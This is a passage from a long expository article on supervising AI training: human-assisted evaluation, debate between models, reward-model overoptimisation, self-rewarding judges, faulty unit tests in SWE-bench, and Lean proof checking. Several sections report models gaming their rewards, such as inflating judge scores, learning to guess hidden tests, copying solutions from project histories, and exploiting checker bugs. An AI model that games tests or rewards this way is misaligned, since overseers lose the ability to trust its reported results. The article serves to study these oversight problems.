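Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors could not. This feedback probably did little to raise the scores, because accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it weakens the experiment as a test of the inner loop, in which non-experts must decide for themselves when a method has become reliable.

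The excluded participants matter less for the value of the labels. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, far above the best model results, so neither was a weak supervisor. With them included, the average unassisted scores would have been about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best. But excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless or harmful, and left only four people per task.

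The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation. The correct answer was always one of four options on the screen, so a random guess was right a quarter of the time. Someone judging a summary of a long report has no list of answers to choose from. The model had also probably seen many multiple-choice questions in training, whereas supervision will be most needed on tasks unlike those a model has trained on.

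### Deferring to the model

People can also beat a model without judging its answers, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed the 2022 conversations. On MMLU, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. The difference was larger in a replication, but there was none on QuALITY. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't mean that talking to the model made them less accurate. It does suggest that long cross-examinations contributed little to the MMLU result.

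A rough calculation shows how far deferring could go. Suppose participants knew some of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest at random. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43%. If they had then copied the model on the other 57%, and it was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

or 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points less than participants achieved, so checking the model against the story may have helped. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the others. It shows that deferring could account for the whole MMLU gain, not that it did. Such a gain would shrink as models learned the facts that people had been contributing.

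Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects in which participants would have little to contribute: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two answer choices, and told them that the model was right most of the time. Its direct answers were correct on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. In 72 cases, someone gave the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together useful information, and in another 20 the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

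A second study gave 106 freelancers access to the web and more time. For each of 48 questions, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were 75% correct. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent it.

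Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the results suggest that careful research can work better when people do not start from the model's answer.

These studies match the oversight problem more closely than MMLU did, because the supervisors knew almost nothing that the model didn't. The studies used only simple kinds of help and older models. Even so, the labels would not have been worth buying. Freelancers earned $17.50 per question, so one label for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $580,000, and the labels would have been no more accurate than GPT-4's own answers.

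### Debate between two models

In the first study, half of the participants read arguments from the model for both answers before talking to it. This helped them on the questions that the model got wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

This set-up resembles debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise strong models. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater has the knowledge and the incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. It could fail if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, or if some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

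*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. However, the judges in the debates had started 10 points lower, which left them more room to improve. A smaller gain on related topics was not statistically significant. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%.

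To train a model with debate, a developer would use the judge's decisions as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies a version in which one model proposes its own answer and a critic chooses whether to agree, so neither has to defend an assigned position. According to the paper, a safety argument based on debate training requires trustworthy rewards as well as assumptions about whether training converges, whether the model explores enough alternatives, and whether debaters can hide a false claim in an argument too tangled to refute.

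The size of the gap between judge and debaters matters too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for debate, one of the four oversight games mentioned earlier, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. A 400-point gap means that the stronger side should win about 10 of every 11 contests. The team ran debates between AI models, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to estimate how a trusted model could supervise a much stronger one, if necessary through a chain of models of increasing strength. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picks a side at random. The rate fell further as the gap grew.

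### Assisted evaluation in 2026

The 2022 assumption that no model broadly exceeds people's abilities is now false for people without specialist training, at least on a wide range of test questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 such people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the strongest models of 2026. Excluding one test that the model had almost mastered, GPT-5-mini answered 69% of questions correctly, while the majority answer of several people was correct 50% of the time. The model led by 19 percentage points on difficult QuALITY questions and by 24 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. People did slightly better on only one test, which involved detecting hidden motives.

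A weaker supervisor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the model. In this study, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Xu and colleagues tried to identify these questions by comparing the people's confidence with the model's, and to use the human answer only on them. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the model alone, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. On questions where the model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, but most of the gain came from questions the model had got right.

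In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on tasks closer to real oversight, such as detecting deception and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions chosen to be difficult for models. Groups of three people scored 62.5% without help, close to the 65.3% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

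People made these corrections less often with assistance. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but 20.6% of the time after seeing up to three candidate answers from the model. Useful corrections therefore fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%. Google's Gemini instead divided each task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With either kind of help, people also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans in one of the tests. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons cannot establish cause.

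For training, these corrections matter more than average accuracy. A label that matches an answer the model already gets right adds little, and one that repeats the model's error reinforces it. Assisted labels can therefore become more accurate on average while giving the model less to learn from. Bowman and colleagues did not report how often participants corrected the model's errors or introduced new ones, so their averages do not show whether training on the labels would have worked. Other researchers have used weak models in place of human supervisors to test how well strong models learn from flawed labels.

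Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, did include training in a sandwiching study. Their non-experts wanted a website but could not write professional requirements for it. The system broke the job into small decisions and asked the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". Across 37 test cases, compared with ordinary conversation, this raised the share of the user's requirements that appeared in the final document from 36% to 55% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it, and from 50% to 67% when GPT-5 did. The team also used feedback from these exchanges as a reward to train the model that asks the questions. In the main tests, however, another language model played the user, with access to the full list of requirements, and a third graded the documents. The study also concerns what users want, which is easier to supervise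 than a medical claim they cannot check, because users can often recognise what they want when they see it.

None of these experiments deals with the volume of work that would need supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no research on how to extend human oversight to large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces.

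Sandwiching is becoming harder to set up. Supervisors weaker than the model are now easy to find, but as models improve, there are fewer tasks on which experts are clearly stronger. Real-world outcomes can sometimes replace the experts' judgments. For example, non-experts could use a model to predict a new drug's side effects, and researchers could grade the predictions when the trial ends. Using older drugs would give results sooner, but researchers would have to be sure that the model had never read about those trials.

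## Reward models that stop tracking quality when optimised

A policy usually learns from a reward model fitted to supervisors' judgements, and that model can score responses wrongly even when the judgements are good. It is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and optimisation favours responses that it scores too highly. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can move a policy before the harm outweighs the benefit. In their experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

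### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring this with people would take a great many comparisons, because every point on the curve needs new judgements of the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They defined its score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

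They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ responses, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the proxy's score. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the natural logarithm, this gives 1.4 for the best of 10 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

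One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model mistakenly scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. The experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, such as the persuasive errors that misled evaluators after RLHF.

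### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, measured in standard deviations above the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement fades. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

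The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking from 22,000 responses raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. Picking from 24 million raises $d$ to 4, and the chosen response is no better on average than a random one.

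The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

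Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to two kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise, some of every gain in the score is luck. Well-behaved noise slows the improvement in true reward but can't reverse it. The true reward falls only if the proxy has learned a pattern that holds in its training data but fails beyond it. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may score length highly, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. The team thinks this second kind of error accounts for most of $\beta$.

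Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, so the peak comes later and is higher. Halving $\beta$ in the illustration moves the peak to $d = 4$, where the original curve had returned to zero, and doubles its height to 2. More data also helps, though its effect is less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement.

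A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping early would, without improving the gold score at any given distance. This second result may depend on the training settings.

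### How much more data helps

The 2022 experiments produced no clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

In this reasoning, the quality of each response is a random draw from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others, so the most they can support is picking the best of $2M$ draws. The expected quality of the best draw grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The limit set by $K$ has the same form, because picking the best of $n$ responses uses a divergence of about $\log n$. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow in step with $\log M$, since a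 smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the flattening is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the formula holds, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 40%. The team has not yet tested it on human preferences or on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

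Overoptimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which some developers use to train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning in 2022 also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

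### A frozen reward model and a moving policy

Developers normally freeze the reward model before they train the policy against it. Its comparisons therefore come from an earlier policy, and $d$ measures how far the current policy has moved from that one. Developers who train a model once and release it can stop near the peak. A model that keeps learning has no such stopping point, since every round of training against the old reward model takes it further along the curve. Updates made for other reasons also change its responses. The danger comes from continuing to optimise the old reward model on responses unlike those it was trained on. Distance alone does no harm, since some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either score, as Gao and colleagues point out.

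The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, one reward model gives a gold score of 1.2, two give 2.6 and four give 4.0. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. The team did not test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances add up, and it must fail for large enough $k$.

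The paper calls human labels expensive but doesn't give a price. As a rough guide, Lambert's example of a small contract is about $500,000 for data that arrives over six weeks. At that rate, each additional reward model costs $500,000, so going from one to four costs $1.5 million. It also takes 18 weeks, because each batch has to compare responses from the policy that the previous stage produced, so the deliveries can't overlap. A refresh might need less data than a first reward model, which would lower the price, but a model updated daily would still change about 40 times while one six-week batch arrived.

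The flattening that Aouad and colleagues found may not apply fully to refreshes. They compared only responses from the starting policy, so new comparisons of the current policy's responses could help more than further comparisons of old ones. They leave that question to future work.

### A judge that learns along with the policy

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, propose dropping the frozen reward model. They argue that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by the level of human performance, and that it can't improve with the policy once it is frozen. In their method, one model both answers prompts and scores the answers. The model scores answers by following instructions, so getting better at following instructions might also make it a better judge.

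The team at Meta and New York University fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they chose because the scores matched human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of 5 three times, giving a short justification before each score. For each prompt, the team made a preference pair from the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, and they used DPO on these pairs to train the next model. They did this twice, with about 4,000 pairs and then 7,000.

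| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of response pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Response length (first model = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but responses also became more than twice as long, and a model used as the grader may favour longer responses. Members of the team also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, which is some reassurance. Mathematics scores rose little on one test and fell slightly on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

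The evidence about the judge is weaker than the argument for it. The human-ranked examples at the start raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, but the two rounds that followed raised it by 3. Agreement with people also can't show that a judge has passed human level. The loop did not run entirely on its own either, since another model wrote the prompts and Claude 2's assessments determined when each round of training stopped. As for the premise, human preferences are limited by what people can recognise as good, which is a higher limit than what they can write.

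### Longer responses and rising scores

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* left open whether the judge would go wrong over more rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) followed up with four rounds on Llama 3 8B. To stop responses from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest response with nearly the top score as the preferred one and the longest response near the bottom as the rejected one, which kept the average length roughly steady. They also suspected that earlier gains had faded because nothing trained the judge. So they gave the model a third role, as a meta-judge that compares two of its own judgements of the same response, and trained the judge on the results.

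The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs that GPT-4 ranked rose only from 56% for the original model to 57% for the final one, where guessing would give 50%. A judge this weak can still improve a policy if its errors are random.

The meta-judge soon became biased towards high scores. After one round of training, it chose the judgement that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%, so the judge learned to give high scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, even though it was scoring responses from the same original model each time. Most scores were then so close to the maximum that they hardly separated good responses from bad ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came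 first, and the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the improvement did not last.

The scores of a frozen reward model become less accurate as the policy changes, though the same response always gets the same score. A judge that keeps learning solves the accuracy problem, but its average score may then rise because responses have improved or because the judge has become more generous, and a developer needs an outside measure to tell which.

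### When self-judging adds anything

Whether a model can learn from its own verdicts depends on what Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average true quality of the generator's responses, and $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that the verifier gives each response. The function $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the distribution of responses after this weighting. The gap is the improvement from keeping only what the verifier accepts. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The GD gap of Saunders and colleagues is a version of this gap with two responses.

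Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 sums right, then accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It keeps 48 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 11 points over the original 60%. If it accepts 80% of both, the gap is zero and training on the accepted answers gains nothing. If it still accepts 80% of the right answers but 90% of the wrong ones, only 57% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them makes the model worse.

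To improve by filtering its own answers, a model must accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. It does not have to judge better than it generates, as is commonly said. If a model got 60 of 100 sums right, then accepted 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, only 54 of its 100 verdicts would be correct. Yet 18 of the 22 answers it accepted (82%) would be right.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems, using 128 answers per problem. The smallest models had no gap or a negative one under nearly every judging method, so they could not improve themselves. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining computation. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the generator's. During repeated self-improvement, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds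 regardless of model size, and the responses became less varied. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required retrieving information.

Self-judging therefore stops improving a model once it achieves its aim of closing the gap. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and used the last answer as a reference for training all three. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the gap shrank by 26% to 40%. The smaller gap means that the models had learned some of what their judgements contained and had less left to learn. The gains levelled off with repeated training.

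New information could reopen the gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. This is encouraging for a model that keeps learning, because its judgement could help it recover answers it had lost.

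The models did worse when a fact changed. After training on a new cure for the same disease, they gave the new cure when asked, but judged both the old and the new cure correct. Davidson and colleagues did not train on these judgements, but a reward based on them would give an outdated answer the same credit as a current one. They also note that new information in the real world rarely comes with a statement that the old information is wrong.

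### Judges that reason before scoring

Many judges now reason in writing before giving a score, whereas the proxies in both scaling-law studies output only a number. Reasoning makes the scores steadier. Song and colleagues compared judges that reasoned first with a method that uses the probability of the single word "Correct" as the score. The one-word method gave a zero or negative gap even for some models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but with reasoning the gap was always positive for medium and large models.

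Training can improve these judges further, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports good results from using one to provide rewards for other models. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately. This could help on the kind of task where the original self-rewarding method gained least.

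However, reasoning doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The judge and meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both reasoned before every score, but the scores still drifted towards 5. The models that accepted both the old and the new cure were also told to reason first. These results don't show where the peak lies for a reasoning judge under heavy optimisation, because the fitted curves come from reward models that don't reason.

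### Updating a reward model from the policy's own responses

Another approach keeps a separate reward model and updates it without new human labels. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of a set of human comparisons, used it to label the rest, and retrained it on its most confident labels. After several rounds, it performed about as well as one trained on all the human labels. Adding similar data helped less with each round and could even do harm. The method reduces the number of human labels needed for the first reward model, but the responses came from existing collections, so it doesn't address a policy whose responses have changed since the reward model was trained.

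SAVE, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, does use the current policy's responses. The team adds a second output to the reward model, $V(x)$, which estimates the average score that the policy's responses to prompt $x$ will receive. Each response then has an advantage,

$$a(x, y) = R(x, y) - V(x)$$

where $R(x, y)$ is its score. At every training step, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and SAVE discards those with an advantage close to zero. It trains the reward model to score the remaining above-average responses higher and the below-average ones lower, then adjusts $V$ to the new average. The updated reward model supplies the rewards for the policy's next step. If $V$ is 2.0 and three responses score 3.5, 2.1 and 0.4, an early update would raise the first score, lower the last and ignore the middle one. The threshold falls during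 training, so later updates include closer calls.

The average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after further training on a fixed set of preference data. Simpler ways of using the policy's responses did not help. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest left accuracy almost unchanged, because the method forced the two scores apart even when both responses were equally good. Replacing the learned estimate $V$ with the plain average of the group lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Training a new policy with the improved reward model raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on a test of general requests from 51.7% to 54.2%.

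These gains are small and come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and from automatic judges. The benchmarks are also fixed sets of responses, so they don't directly measure whether the reward model stays accurate on what the policy writes later. Accuracy still reached 76.5% with the policy frozen, which suggests fresh responses account for only part of the improvement.

The larger difficulty is that SAVE uses the reward model's own scores to label responses as good, so an update can make the model's existing preferences sharper and more consistent but adds no new evidence about what people want. If the reward model overrates long answers, those answers will tend to score above the average, and SAVE will raise their scores further. Correcting such a bias requires outside information, which a modest number of new human comparisons could provide where people can judge the responses.

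## Hand-built checks: unit tests and proof checkers

A reward model learns errors from the judgements it is trained on. An automatic check doesn't learn from judgements, but someone has to write it, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever the check accepts. In programming, the check is usually a set of unit tests, and in mathematics it can be a proof checker. Unit tests leave much more room for human error because people write them separately for each task, while a single proof checker works for every theorem.

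### How tests decide whether a code change is right

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, uses such tests to measure how well models repair real software. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the project's programmers addressed the issue, and must change the code without seeing the tests.

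OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the programmers' own fix. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they detect damage to the rest of the program. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. But the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, and other changes might resolve the issue equally well.

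OpenAI knew about this weakness when it chose the 500 tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults that the first review had missed in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

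The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details the issue never specified. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model was given only one. The other 5.1% had various faults.

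OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

Models passed some of the faulty tasks anyway, because they had seen the answers in training. The fixes are public, and AI developers train models on the websites that host them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the issue. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about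 every task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

### What a faulty test teaches

A faulty test gives wrong scores in a benchmark, but in training those scores also change the model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the type-hint task and eight are correct, but only one of the eight happens to use the name `get_annotation`, which the test requires. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 get 0, so the average is about 0.06. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with this average, making the rewarded attempt more likely and the other 15 less likely. It penalises the other seven correct attempts exactly as much as the eight wrong ones. Over many such tasks, the model learns to guess what a hidden test might require. Tests for unrequested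 behaviour similarly teach it to add unrequested features.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that the company had recommended. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 200 of its 731 public tasks, and a separate team of engineers found faults in 249. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the fault that the engineers named most often was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests. The agents' figure was 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3%, so at least a tenth of the tasks must be broken ones that these models pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

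When a weak test is used as a reward, an incomplete fix earns the same credit as a complete one. The incomplete fix is usually easier to find, so the model can learn to produce mostly incomplete fixes. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Models can also avoid the task altogether by copying a solution, and a training run with that loophole would reward the copying in full. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

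The usual difficulty filter removes only some of the faulty tests. It discards many overly strict tests, because almost every attempt fails them, but keeps many weak ones. As the model improves, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the problems it still fails, as they did among the tasks that were hard for o3.

Unit tests thus share a problem with human labels. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of the tasks they approved had serious faults. Better models help find such faults, and OpenAI says they now make it practical to inspect tests at scale. But then the quality of the check again depends partly on a model's judgement.

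### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, so that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists examples that include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A very short one looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
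```

The text before `:=` states that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order. The text after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact from Lean's library. As *AIProver* (2026) explains, Lean represents a theorem as a type and its proof as a term of that type. A type is a kind of object. Just as the number 3 has the type "natural number", a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 has the type "2 + 2 = 4". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a small program called the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, so the check works even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

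An automatic grader needs a few more rules because Lean lets a writer leave a gap in a proof by typing `sorry`, or add an axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. The grader in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) accepts a file only if it contains all the required theorems, builds without errors, and has no `sorry`, new axioms or similar tricks. These rules serve the same purpose as the tests in a programming task, but nobody has to rewrite them for each theorem.

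### Training on a million translated problems

Few people write mathematics in Lean, so there were few formal problems to train on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof got around this shortage. The team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from natural language into Lean, and used it to translate about a million of them. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each formal statement. The team trained AlphaProof's language model on each one that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems.

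AlphaProof worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six contest problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, using its own variations of the contest problems.

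When a translating model makes a mistake during training, the policy learns from a slightly different problem than the one intended. This does little harm, because the mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and a proof of it is a valid example of reasoning. In the contest, a correct proof of the wrong statement would have earned nothing, so people translated the six problems by hand.

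The kernel applies the same rules however difficult the theorem is. A harder proof may take longer to check, but checking it doesn't require more insight, so the reward stays accurate as the model improves. The danger is that a stronger model is also better at finding bugs in the checker. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that Lean has already had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. The remedy is to check the proof with several independently written kernels, because a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in all of them.

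### The Riemann hypothesis

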